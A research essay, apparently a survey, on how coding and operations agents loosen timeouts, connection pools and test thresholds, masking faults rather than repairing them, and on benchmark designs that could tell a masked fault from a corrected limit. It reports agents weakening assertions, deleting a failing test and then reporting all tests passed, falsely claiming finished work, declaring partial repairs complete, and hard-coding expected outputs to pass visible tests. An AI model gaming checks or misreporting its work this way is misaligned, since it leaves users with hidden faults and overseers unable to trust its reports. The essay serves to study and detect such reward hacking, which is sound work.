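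Once an agent has loosened a limit too far, later agents may have no reason to notice. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) found that coding agents discover which tests need repair by running them and seeing which fail. This finds broken tests but misses tests that still pass even though they no longer check the right behavior. A test whose timeout is too long would be easy to miss for the same reason.

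### Case reports

Some reports describe individual repairs in enough detail to show what happened to a limit. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to repair flaky tests at Uber. Over six months, the tool tried to repair 1,115 tests, reproduced the failures of 798 and produced fixes for 380. Developers accepted 197 of those fixes.

In one test, the program sometimes began a second pass through a loop before it acted on the signal to stop. The tool raised the interval between passes from 1 millisecond to 200, and the developers accepted the change. The old interval was too short for even a correctly working program to stop in time, so the change looks like a legitimate correction, although a slow enough machine could still need more than 200 milliseconds.

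Another test required the program to make a certain call, but on a busy machine the test could end before the call happened. When Li and colleagues gave the model only the test code, it settled on allowing at most one call, which lowered the required number from one to zero. The test would then pass even if a bug stopped the program from making the call. When the model could read more of the program's code, it made the test wait for the call. Developers told the researchers that they didn't want easier fixes like the first one.

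FlakyGuard sends developers a fix only after the test has passed as many reruns as the tool used to reproduce the failure, normally 1,000. Weakening a requirement makes the test easier to pass, so the reruns can't replace a developer's judgment. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 380 fixes loosened a limit.

Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a business web application. The system eventually got seven of the ten groups of tests to pass. One group passed after a "navigation-timeout fix", and another after several repairs, including one involving a timeout. Lee doesn't say whether the system lengthened the timeouts or made the tests wait for a better signal that the page was ready, so the paper doesn't establish that either fix loosened a limit.

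In two of the seven successes, the system more clearly failed to make a repair. In one group, it replaced a requirement that a value equal 5 with one that almost any value would satisfy. In the other, it deleted a failing test and then reported that all the remaining tests had passed. Lee classified the outcomes alone, for a single anonymized application, and did not publish the raw logs. The cases show that such edits happen but give little idea of how often.

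*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes an agent that would name a root cause and then choose the easier fix downstream. It also reports that agents could implement a better design efficiently once someone described it, which suggests that the easier fix wasn't always due to a lack of programming ability. An agent told to remove all its regular expressions, a kind of text-matching rule, left some in place but reported that it had removed them all. This is one person's experience of one project with models from 2025, but it is a good reason not to rely on agents' own descriptions when counting their edits.

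### How to count loosening edits

Researchers could count such changes directly in public pull requests. The version of the AIDev collection that Qi and colleagues used contained 2.7 million pull requests by agents, including 71,677 in popular projects (those with more than 100 GitHub stars). *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) uses a later version and a second large collection, MOSAIC-3M. Milanese and colleagues' dataset is smaller and covers only Java projects, but it already includes human pull requests from the same projects.

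A program would compare each changed file before and after the pull request and find numbers that changed beside names such as `timeout`, `max_retries` or `fail_under`. It would also need to recognize deleted limits and limits without such names, like the length of a sleep or the bound in an assertion. Researchers should include configuration files, because a search of source code alone would miss the limits set there.

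The program would then record whether each edit loosened or tightened the limit. It can't treat every larger number as looser, because raising a coverage threshold tightens it and a timeout of 0 often means no limit. It also has to convert units, since a change from 60 seconds to 30,000 milliseconds halves the limit. People should check a sample of the program's decisions, as Banik and colleagues did with 384 changes. Their program's category matched the human reviewers' 86.7% of the time, which would be too low for a count of rare edits unless people also checked the edits it found.

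The number of loosening edits per pull request would be hard to interpret, since most pull requests probably involve no failure caused by a limit. Ghaleb collected nearly 100,000 automated runs from agents' pull requests. Where the logs survive, researchers could find the runs that failed because of a limit and calculate how often the agent's next commit loosened that limit. This would still miss failures that appeared only on the agent's own machine.

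Judging whether an edit was justified takes more work. Reviewers who don't know whether an agent or a human made the change should sort a random sample into edits that corrected a limit, edits that hid a fault, and unclear cases. The changed line alone rarely shows which kind of edit it is, so they would also need to run the code, preferably alongside an earlier version known to be good. This would exclude many projects. Milanese and colleagues could automatically build only 150 of their 391 projects, and got usable test results from 95.

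Suppose 10% of the loosening edits made by humans masked a fault, and 15% of those made by agents did. Researchers would need a sample of about 700 such edits from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A merge doesn't prove that an edit was right. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged pull requests in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Only 18 delivered the claimed improvement, while three fell short of it and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

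Human engineers also lengthen timeouts often, so the agents' rate means little unless it is compared with human edits to the same kinds of limits, in the same projects and in pull requests of similar size. Milanese and colleagues found that agents and humans changed test code almost equally often across all projects combined, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, however, the odds were 1.65 times higher for agents. The combined figures hid this difference because agents did more of their work in projects that tested less. A combined count of loosening edits could mislead in the same way. If agents worked mostly in projects with slow CI machines, they would appear to lengthen timeouts unusually often, even though any developer there would have needed to.

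Researchers could then follow each edit, whether by an agent or a human, for the same period, such as six months, and record whether anyone restored the old limit, raised it again or fixed a fault behind the original error. In the Java data, projects merged 40% of the agent-supported pull requests in the last two months of the study, which would leave little time for problems to appear. A later fix would be good evidence that the edit had masked a fault, but not finding one would prove little, because the edit removed the error that would have prompted someone to look.

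### Edits that the public record misses

Counting only merged pull requests could bias the result in either direction. Reviewers may reject unjustified loosening, which would make agents look more careful than they are. But earlier research cited by Milanese and colleagues found that agents' unmerged pull requests fail CI more often, and an agent can avoid such a failure by loosening a limit. Loosening edits would then be more common in merged work than in agents' work overall. Researchers should therefore include unmerged pull requests, though they often won't learn why a project rejected one. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, 61% of rejections had no stated reason.

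A reviewer may also notice a loosened limit and restore it before the merge. The final version then shows no change to the limit, so researchers counting these changes need to examine every commit in a pull request as well as its overall effect.

If unlabeled agent pull requests are counted as human, the two groups will look more alike. Suppose agents loosen a limit in 6% of their pull requests and humans in 3%. If agents wrote a fifth of the pull requests counted as human, that group's rate would be 3.6%, and agents would appear to loosen limits 1.7 times as often as humans, instead of twice as often.

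Labeled agent work may not be typical either. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* found that merge rates were 6 to 12 percentage points lower for pull requests with disclosed agent involvement than for human ones. When agent involvement was not disclosed, merge rates were similar to those for human pull requests for most kinds of change. Even a correct label doesn't show who chose the limit, since a developer may have told the agent to raise the timeout or edited the line themselves.

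Loosening edits that an agent makes on the command line, or directly on a running service, never reach a repository at all.

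## Tests of agents repairing live services

Tests on live services reveal some of the edits that never reach a repository. In these tests, researchers break a running system on purpose, ask an agent to repair it, and measure how the system behaves afterwards.

Raising a limit is a normal repair on a running service. An online shop that gains customers needs more memory and database connections, and an engineer who provides them is usually right. An agent can make the same change with one command. But a bad value may cause harm only when traffic rises or a program restarts, so a service that looks healthy a minute after the change may still have the fault.

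### Connection pools

Opening a database connection takes time, so programs usually keep a pool of open connections and lend them to requests. This connection pool has a size limit. When every connection is busy, new requests have to wait, and some of them time out.

The average number of busy connections is the number of requests per second multiplied by the time each request holds a connection. Suppose a chat service runs as four identical copies, each handling 200 requests per second, and each request holds a connection for 0.05 seconds. Each copy then keeps an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 connections busy. A pool of 8 connections per copy is too small because it can serve only 8 / 0.05 = 160 requests per second, so the queue grows by 40 requests every second. A pool of 20 leaves room for bursts.

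A pool of 50 works just as well on an ordinary day, since each copy still uses about 10 connections. But the database has a limit too, say 100 connections across all programs. If the database loses an index and each request now takes 0.25 seconds, each copy needs 50 connections to keep up. Pools of 20 hold the four copies to 80 connections in total, which leaves at least 20 for other programs. With pools of 50, the copies try to open 200, so the database rejects the excess and programs unrelated to the chat service also start to fail.

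In that situation, no pool size solves the problem. Each copy needs 50 connections to keep up, but four pools of 30 already exceed the database's limit, so someone has to restore the index.

### A health check and a safety check

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 incidents to repair. Thirteen are in a workplace chat application modeled on Slack, six are in business software from Frappe, and one is in Saleor, a platform for online shops. Many of the incidents involve limits. Six include a faulty connection pool, two include a faulty cap on database connections per user, and one concerns a database's statement timeout.

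The agent works from a container inside the system. It can read metrics and logs, can change only what its permissions allow, and has one hour. The researchers tested ten models, each with a coding tool such as Codex or Claude Code. They ran each model three times per task at every available reasoning level, which came to 150 trials per task and 3,000 in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its trials overall and about 64% at its best reasoning level.

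When the agent finishes or runs out of time, a verifier applies two tests, which the researchers call gates. The outcome gate keeps fresh traffic running for three minutes and measures errors, delays and the share of requests that succeed. It compares the results with measurements the researchers took on the intact application before any trial.

The safety gate tests whether the repair lasts. The verifier restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, then checks that the repaired setting is still in place. It also checks that the agent stayed within the task's permitted scope and left protected data and settings alone. A trial succeeds only if it passes both gates. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

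The paper's table of gate verdicts covers all 3,000 trials:

| | Passed safety | Failed safety |
|---|---|---|
| Passed health | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed health | 246 | 625 |

A health check alone would have accepted 2,129 trials, but 990 of those, nearly half, failed on safety. Not all of these failures are masked faults. Some agents left part of the fault in place, some made changes that would not survive a restart, and others changed a setting that the task did not permit them to change.

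The gap is wider on the six tasks with a faulty pool. Their rows in the same table add up to 900 trials, of which 812 ended with a healthy service but only 248 passed both gates. Five of the six tasks also contain another fault, so the pool did not cause every failure.

### A pool that looks large enough

In one of these tasks, a service can recover while its connection pool remains too small. The chat application has faults in its channel service's connection pool and in the setting that controls how it checks channel membership. The task's name, "sends-fail-strict-pool-16", suggests that the pool starts at 16 connections. Under load, a strict-consistency mode turns on and users can no longer send messages reliably. Fu and colleagues don't explain how the two faults interact, but stricter checks probably make each request hold a connection for longer, so a small pool runs out.

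For a full repair, the agent has to fix both faults by turning off the strict mode and raising the pool size to within a set range. The paper doesn't give the minimum or maximum.

All 150 trials ended with a healthy service, but only 15 passed the safety gate. Agents completed the full repair in about 13% of trials. In most of the others, the agent probably turned off the strict mode, saw messages going through again, and left the connection pool unchanged. The service would then work until something else increased the demand for connections. In this task, an agent could leave a fault in place without loosening anything, and the correct repair included raising a limit.

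Two other tasks contain the same pair of faults:

| Task | Healthy service | Passed both gates | Full repair completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mode turns on | 140 of 150 | 55 of 150 | 40% |
| Strict mode, "plausible" pool | 101 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 15% |
| Strict mode, pool of 16 | 150 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 13% |

From the task names, it seems the pool starts at a more believable size in the second and third tasks. If so, agents were much more likely to correct a pool whose size looked obviously wrong than one that looked reasonable. An agent can avoid missing a wrong size that looks reasonable by working out how many connections the traffic needs, as in the chat example.

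### Raising a pool too far

In another task, the pool is the only fault, and messages fail during a "compliance window" (the term comes from the task's name). Agents made the reference repair in 88% of trials, but only 58% passed both gates. In another 51 trials, agents left the service healthy but failed on safety.

Models that did well on this task did badly on the two with plausible-looking pools. OpenAI's four models passed 54 of 60 trials here, but only 1 of 120 on the other two tasks. Anthropic's three models passed 8 of 45 here and 27 of 90 there. Anthropic's models may raise pool sizes more readily, which would help when a pool is too small but looks normal, and hurt when the maximum is close. This is a guess, because Fu and colleagues don't report the sizes each model chose, and the two companies' models also used different coding tools.

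The paper's breakdown of failures includes 57 in which the agent changed the intended setting past its allowed bound. This is the closest figure in the paper to a count of limits raised too far, but these edits didn't necessarily loosen anything. The figure covers settings of every kind, and the paper doesn't say whether the agents set them too high or too low.

A separate analysis covers what agents did after completing the full repair. They completed it in roughly 380 trials on the six pool tasks, and in 38 of those (about 10%) they then raised the pool past its maximum.

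Agents more often left a connection pool too small than made one too large. In 252 failed trials, a pool remained below its minimum. The agents cannot see the verifier's checks, so some that exceeded the maximum may not have known what it was, but they could have looked up how many connections the database accepts.

These counts can't be combined with the table of gate verdicts. The breakdown covers 1,948 failures, but the table contains 1,861. The analysis of completed repairs reports 340 trials that failed only on health, while the table has 246 in total. The paper doesn't explain either difference.

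### Repairs that did not last

In 782 of the failures in the breakdown, the agent's change was in place when it declared the repair complete but was lost after a restart or the next trigger. Many of these changes had nothing to do with limits, but a change to a limit can easily be lost the same way. If an agent raises a pool's size in the running program but not in the saved configuration, the next restart brings back the old value.

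On the 12 tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 trials and declared it complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 trials passed.

Agents often failed the test even after a complete repair. Those that then stopped making changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that continued. The extra changes probably caused some of the failures, as when agents enlarged a pool that was already big enough. But agents are also more likely to keep changing things when the service is slow to recover, so the extra changes may not explain the whole difference.

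The statement-timeout task, in the Saleor shop, shows the opposite problem to the pool of 16. Agents made the reference change in 93% of trials, but only 34% passed. In the table of gate verdicts, 91 of the 150 trials passed on safety but failed on health. Fu and colleagues attribute such failures in general to agents that stopped before the service had recovered or left damage from the fault unrepaired. The task uses PostgreSQL, where a timeout set for a particular user or database applies only to new connections, so pooled connections that were already open could keep the old timeout for a while. The paper doesn't specify whether the correct timeout was longer or shorter than the faulty one.

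A single successful check can also mislead an agent. In a separate experiment with one model, the researchers had an outside process reintroduce a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after trying a write during the brief moment when writes worked. An agent that raises a timeout and sees one request succeed has similarly weak evidence that it has fixed the problem.

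### Other definitions of a repair

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether repairs last, using 12 tasks and 18 combinations of models and coding tools. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a system worked again, 80.9% on whether the repair was durable, and 38.9% on whether the agent had cleaned up. Not every task includes every kind of check, so these percentages don't all describe the same set of repairs. One task concerns a connection pool, but the totals don't show how agents handled it.

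*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 problems that focuses on recovery. A repair succeeds if it resolves the fault and the system is healthy again. The agents succeeded in 40.4% to 78.5% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the best ones in *Incident-Arena*. Clark and colleagues write that for self-sustaining overloads, the verifier has to keep observing the system to distinguish recovery from relapse, but they don't say for how long.

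In one case study, a shop's front end was missing a setting it needed to send requests. An agent called Stratus noticed that a different program had a low memory limit, decided that this was the cause, and raised the limit without ever inspecting the front end. The edit did not mask the fault, since the front end was still broken and the error remained, but it loosened a limit for no reason.

Agents made a similar mistake when the fault was a wrong database password. They often blamed the resulting crashes on low memory limits, although a basic network check had succeeded while the database connection failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed memory limits. A low limit seems to be a tempting explanation because it is easy to find and change.

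In other problems, agents missed a limit that they should have removed. Clark and colleagues combined a fault in the application, such as a 50-millisecond timeout with 30 retries, with a cap on processor time or memory. The intended repair is to remove the cap and restart the application. Agents usually found the fault in the application but almost never the cap, which produced no errors of its own. Some restored the service by correcting the application and restarting it. If the cap was still in place, the next surge in traffic could cause the same failure.

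Agents can therefore restore a service without knowing what was wrong with it. When their diagnosis was incorrect, they still succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs, compared with 68% to 89% when it was correct. Some agents corrected their diagnosis along the way, so not all of these successes were luck. Weaker tests of recovery are much easier to pass. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, by repeatedly restarting containers, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

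*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires the recovery to last longer. It introduces about 60 faults in an hour, many of them overlapping, and calls on the agent every two minutes. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair normally counts only if the symptom disappears and stays away until then. In the paper's worked example, an agent restarts a service and the symptom goes away but then returns, so the agent gets no credit for a repair.

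For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for linking the fault to its alerts, another third for also finding the cause, and the last third for also repairing it. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, but the method that earned it repaired fewer than 2% of the faults, and no method repaired more than 2.4%.

The low repair rate is partly due to the pace of the test and to the models, which Tian and colleagues chose for their low cost. When they introduced only five faults and left them active until the end of the run, one agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Other conditions differed too, so the lighter load may not explain all the improvement. But agents in the full test also chose the wrong remedies. With most methods, agents directed more than half their actions at a faulty service and still repaired almost nothing.

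Even under this definition, a masked fault could count as repaired. The catalog of faults includes both memory limits that are too small, where raising the limit is the right repair, and memory leaks. If an agent raised the limit on a leaking program and delayed its next crash by an hour, the symptom would not return before the benchmark removed the leak, so the edit would apparently count as a repair. The three minutes of traffic in *Incident-Arena* would not expose the leak either, though a maximum for the memory setting might.

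### Correct diagnosis, invalid action

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosis from repair. Its benchmark, R2Act, contains records of 302 incidents in a demonstration shop. The models are given logs, metrics and other evidence rather than investigating the shop themselves. They then name the cause and choose a recovery action, which is valid if it appears on a list of acceptable repairs for that incident.

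The five models that could retrieve additional material usually found the cause. But even when they correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases.

Often the plan was incomplete, so an "invalid" action did not necessarily loosen a limit and would not necessarily have hidden a fault. All five models scored zero on the 96 incidents involving DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and the researchers note that the plans often left out the required target. These incidents account for about four-fifths of the invalid actions by the best model, GLM. A fixed rule given the correct diagnosis also produced invalid actions 40% of the time, so a diagnosis at this level of detail often isn't enough to determine the listed repair.

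When a service was short of memory, the benchmark's listed repair was to raise its memory limit. The models identified the right service at least 97% of the time but gave a valid plan in only 29% to 65% of cases. As in the pool tasks, they often failed to loosen a limit when that was the listed repair.

It is less clear whether the benchmark should count a higher memory limit as a repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues created the memory shortage with Chaos Mesh, a tool that artificially disturbs a running system. A higher limit gives the service more room but doesn't stop whatever is using the memory. Clark and colleagues object to such tools because, they argue, the tools produce symptoms without a defect, so the only real repair is to stop the tool. If a defect in the program had caused the same shortage, raising the limit could have masked it.

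Qi, Luan and colleagues also carried out one model's plans on a live system and checked the system's health within 75 seconds. Of the 302 plans, 146 were valid and restored the service. This shows that these actions can work in the short term, which may be all an operator needs during an outage.

### Temporary relief and lasting repair

Most of these tests arguably undervalue quick relief. If customers can't send messages, raising the pool limit may get the service working in a minute, while finding the missing index could take hours. The Amazon engineers who lengthened a 20-millisecond timeout knew it was a workaround and later removed the cause. Temporary relief is sensible if the new limit doesn't endanger anything else, the operator records it, and someone follows it with a lasting repair.

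*Incident-Arena* gives an agent that restores the service with a temporary change, and clearly says the change is temporary, the same score as one that leaves the service down. This is reasonable for a test of complete repairs, but it could teach agents to leave customers waiting while they look for the cause of an outage.

*SRE-Marathon* comes closer, because it measures the harm to users separately from the repair. At each moment, let *e* be the share of requests that fail, *ℓ* the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and *q* the number of requests per second. The total harm is

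*D* = ∫ min(1, *e* + *ℓ*) × *q* dt

Tian and colleagues divide this by the harm in a run with no agent. If 240 requests fail or are slow without an agent and 120 with one, the result is 50%. An agent that restarts a service and keeps it working for five minutes reduces *D*, even though it gets no credit for a repair.

The measure is still too noisy to reward small improvements. One agent, Orbit, never changed anything in the system, so its result should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Another agent took only five actions in three runs and scored 124.3%. Benchmark designers who wanted to credit agents for reducing harm would need to repeat each run, including the one without an agent, to find out how much the harm varies by chance.

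It would also need to test the temporary fix and the lasting repair at different times. Suppose the lost index raises the time per request in the chat example from 0.05 seconds to 0.11. Each copy then needs 200 × 0.11 = 22 connections, more than its pool of 20, and requests begin to queue. Raising each pool to 24 restores the service. The four copies can then use up to 96 of the database's 100 connections, which is acceptable for a few hours but leaves only four for other programs.

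In the first stage, the benchmark would measure how quickly the service recovered and whether the new limit stayed within a safe maximum. The agent would also have to record the old and new values, the suspected cause, and the condition for removing the change. The verifier should compare this record with the actual settings, since agents in *Incident-Arena* often declared partial repairs complete. An agent that raised the pool limit should get credit for relief if it said it had restored the service without finding the cause, but not if it reported the incident as resolved.

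The second stage would come later, with the temporary limit still in place and no error to prompt the agent. The agent, or another one that has only the record, would have to find the missing index and restore it. The verifier would then set the pool back to 20, restart the service and repeat the traffic that caused the incident. If the service stayed healthy, the repair would count as lasting. If the agent argued that the old limit was too small, for example because traffic had grown, the benchmark would have to test that claim instead of automatically restoring the old value.

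Gao and colleagues plan tasks with a similar requirement. In their example, a growing service runs out of network addresses. The agent would have to change how the system allocates addresses, not just get a few containers running again, and the verifier would repeat the surge to test whether the new design can handle it.

The benchmark should report relief and lasting repair as separate scores. If it added them together, an agent that never found a cause could make up for it by raising limits quickly, and a team choosing an agent could not tell this from the total.

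## How a benchmark could tell a masked fault from a corrected limit

A benchmark that checks only whether the failing test now passes can't distinguish a masked fault from a corrected limit. Both order-history cases end with the same edit and a passing test. *The Verification Horizon* notes a similar problem with bug fixes in general, where a repair of the root cause and a workaround that suppresses the symptom can pass the same tests.

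The benchmark therefore needs evidence beyond the visible test. Researchers who study reward hacking have tried several ways to get it, but each would catch only some masked faults.

### Flagging edits

The easiest method is to record whether the agent changed a file it should have left alone. *EvilGenie* compares this method with held-out tests, model judges and human review on 154 hard programming problems. Of three commercial agents, only Gemini CLI altered the test script. It did so in six runs, and none of the changes helped a wrong solution pass. In five runs, it deleted the script after its solution had passed, apparently to clean up. In the sixth, it edited the script because it suspected an input or output problem, and the edit also removed the time limit on the tests. *EvilGenie* counts this edit as reward hacking, although the solution was correct and also passed the original script.

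An edit check also misses changes to limits in unprotected files and overrides on the command line. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that could catch both. It places text games inside a wrapper that handles every action the agent takes. The games contain planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the answer, and the wrapper automatically flags any use of them. Across 21 games, 12 models used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A similar wrapper around a software project could record every change to a limit, wherever the agent made it.

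Flagging an agent for using the shortcut is fair only if using it is always wrong. Reading the answer to a word game is nearly always wrong, although Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open the answer file out of curiosity. Raising a timeout, however, is sometimes the right fix.

The tampering counts in *The Verification Horizon* also don't show how many of the edits were justified. An automated review of training runs found tampering with the evaluation harness, which includes changed timeouts and retries, in 8.25% of runs, and tampering with the test oracle, which includes weakened assertions, in 3.69%. These runs passed their tests less often than average (41% and 47%, compared with 60% overall), perhaps because the edits rarely helped or because the agent made them mostly on hard tasks.

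### Held-out tests

A benchmark can also keep some tests hidden from the agent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible set of tests and a held-out set. They measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out)

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them without adding requirements. In one run, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

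Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap between the two pass rates therefore measures how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality, whether or not the agent did anything improper. Not distinguishing these cases would be acceptable in a benchmark for masked faults, which mainly has to establish whether the fault is still there.

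Held-out tests can detect repairs made in the wrong place. In the 12 simple tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined, the agents' fixes passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's tests, which check behavior where the fault originates.

But a held-out test can have a bad limit too. If it requires the order history to load within 30 seconds, a correct program on a slow CI machine will fail. Something similar happened in *EvilGenie*, where 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Ten of them involved reward hacking or a method that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, and three of those used a correct but slow algorithm, which presumably exceeded the script's six-second limit. Three incomplete solutions also happened to pass every test, including the held-out ones.

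A better held-out test would measure something that doesn't depend on the machine's speed, such as the number of rows the query reads, which jumps when the index is missing. Writing such a test requires knowing how the fault works, and the designer knows this because they planted the fault.

### Restoring the old limit

Another method is to undo the suspicious edit and see what changes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) does this in a simulated task where an agent must match orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can inflate this score by dropping unfinished orders from the report or by marking them complete without doing the work.

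After each run, a program replays the agent's actions, reverses the effect of any such manipulation and recalculates the score. In three scripted runs, the visible score was 100% although only half the orders were right. One run contained only honest mistakes, so the program had nothing to reverse and the score stayed at 100%. In the other two, the score fell to 50%, which shows that the manipulation had raised it.

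If an agent raised a timeout from 30 seconds, a benchmark could restore the old value, keep the rest of the agent's work, and rerun the test. If the test fails, it had passed only because of the longer timeout. That alone doesn't make the edit wrong, because a working program on a slow machine would also fail, so the benchmark also has to run a trusted version of the program with the old limit on the same machine.

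| What the agent did | Agent's version, old limit | Trusted version, old limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the fault | Passes | Passes |
| Masked the fault | Fails | Passes |
| Corrected the limit | Fails | Fails |

*SWE-Cycle* (2026) uses a related check on tests that agents write. It runs the tests with the bug fix removed from the program, when they should fail, and again with the fix restored, when they should pass. If the bug were a slowdown, a new test with too long a timeout would pass both times and get no credit.

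A benchmark that restores the old limit can miss a fault if that limit was generous. The healthy query takes 2 seconds, and the original timeout was 30 seconds. An agent that cuts the faulty query from 45 seconds to 20 will pass with the old timeout, even though customers still wait ten times as long as they should.

### Load and repeated triggers

The benchmark can catch a partial repair like this by comparing the measured quantity with its normal range. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes a banking application in which researchers split one service into several, raising the time per request from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. An agent merged the services again and brought the time down to 9.04 milliseconds. Repeated runs of the reference version took between 9.05 and 9.39 milliseconds, so the agent had removed essentially all of the slowdown.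 A test with a 30-millisecond timeout would have passed both before and after the repair.

Some faults appear only under heavy traffic or after a restart. A benchmark can create those conditions, as *Incident-Arena* does when it runs fresh traffic and then restarts the service or repeats the trigger. It may also have to speed up slow faults. A leak that takes 60 hours to reach the old memory limit would take 36 minutes at 100 times the normal traffic, if it grows in proportion to traffic. If the leak depends on elapsed time instead, the benchmark would need a simulated clock or a much longer run.

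The same checks can test whether a corrected limit still protects anything. If the benchmark makes a call hang, a 120-second timeout will stop it but a timeout of 0 will not, so an agent that chose 0 shouldn't get credit for correcting the limit.

### A model as judge

A model can read an agent's work and judge whether it looks legitimate. In *EvilGenie*, this worked well on problems with sound tests, where GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and caught every case that human reviewers had confirmed. But there were only 12 confirmed cases in 308 submissions, and the reviewers mostly examined submissions that some method had already flagged. On the few problems with defective tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two submissions and missed two cases. Both misses involved an incorrect test that GPT-5 had not been shown.

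Judges seem to do worse on edits that manipulate the test environment, such as changing the timeout of a failing test instead of fixing the code. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from earlier datasets, and the best classified 93% correctly. In the category covering these edits, the four stronger models that completed the whole evaluation were right only 54% to 72% of the time. These figures are rough because the category had at most 43 examples.

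A judge that sees only a changed timeout has to guess whether the program was slow because of a fault. In the sorting experiment, the monitor often took a changed limit for a bug fix. More evidence can make detection much more accurate. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward-hacking detectors on 456 runs labeled by people. The one that saw only the transcript was right 36% of the time. The paper's own system, which also records what happened on the machines running the test, was right 96% of the time. Such records could show that an agent overrode a timeout on the command line, but someone would still have to judge whether the new value was right.

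An LLM judge may mention the relevant action without flagging it as manipulation. Kezendirane tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge on 25 runs in which a scripted agent raised its score by completing extra orders nobody had asked for. The judge usually mentioned the extra orders in its explanation but flagged none of the runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. On manipulations that Kezendirane had defined in advance, two simple rules caught all 14 cases, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. The judge caught 9 of them, also with one false alarm.

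A benchmark for limit changes should therefore use measurements to determine whether a fault remains, and a model judge mainly to read the agent's final report.

### A paired design

An agent that never changes a limit would get a perfect score for avoiding masking on a benchmark made up only of planted faults, so the benchmark also needs cases where the limit is wrong.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found that testing both cases where an agent should change the code and cases where it shouldn't can change the conclusion. They gave agents reports of 200 already-fixed bugs, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. A prompt telling them to reproduce the bug first, and to stop if there was nothing to fix, raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct inaction from 60.5% to 88.5%. But when the earlier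 fix was incomplete or wrong, the same prompt raised its rate of wrongful inaction from 77.3% to 93.6%. The prompt would have looked like a clear improvement if the researchers had tested only finished fixes.

No published benchmark appears to test agents both on limits that should stay and on limits that should be loosened. The design proposed here would do so with two versions of each task that show the same error and have the same limit. In the faulty version, the program contains a planted fault and the limit is right, while in the wrong-limit version the program has no fault and the limit is too strict.

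| Error in both versions | Faulty version | Wrong-limit version | Evidence the agent can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout: a test exceeds 30 seconds | A database index is missing | The CI machine is slower than the one used to set the limit | Running time of the last good version on the same machine |
| Retry count: an upload fails after 3 attempts | A timing bug spoils half of all attempts | The receiving service normally refuses up to five requests while it wakes up | The service's documentation, and how often the last good version fails |
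| Memory quota: the system kills a program at 1,000 MB | The program leaks memory | A cache fills up and levels off at 1,200 MB | Memory readings beyond the old quota |
| Threshold: accuracy is 0.87 and the minimum is 0.88 | A code change made the model worse | The team adopted harder test data | Accuracy of the last good version on the same data |
| Tolerance: a result is off by one part in a million | Someone entered a constant with too few digits | The team deliberately switched to less precise arithmetic | The same calculation at higher precision |

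In the tolerance pair, higher precision removes the difference if rounding caused it, but not if the constant is wrong.

The agent must be able to obtain this evidence, or the benchmark will measure guessing. The agent needs the project's history, a working older version, and permission and enough time to run both versions. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* describes an agent that could have fixed a problem but lacked the runtime data to recognize how serious it was. The prompt should allow the agent to change a limit if the evidence supports it.

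Before testing any agent, the designer should confirm that loosening the limit removes the error in both versions, because otherwise an agent couldn't mask the fault in the faulty version that way. A trusted copy of the program should pass under the old limit in the faulty version and fail under it in the wrong-limit version. The designer also needs a reference repair that passes all the final checks.

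These pairs cover only limits that produce an error. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* found that agents tend to overlook tests that still pass, so the benchmark could include separate tasks in which agents look for limits that no longer catch faults.

### Three scores

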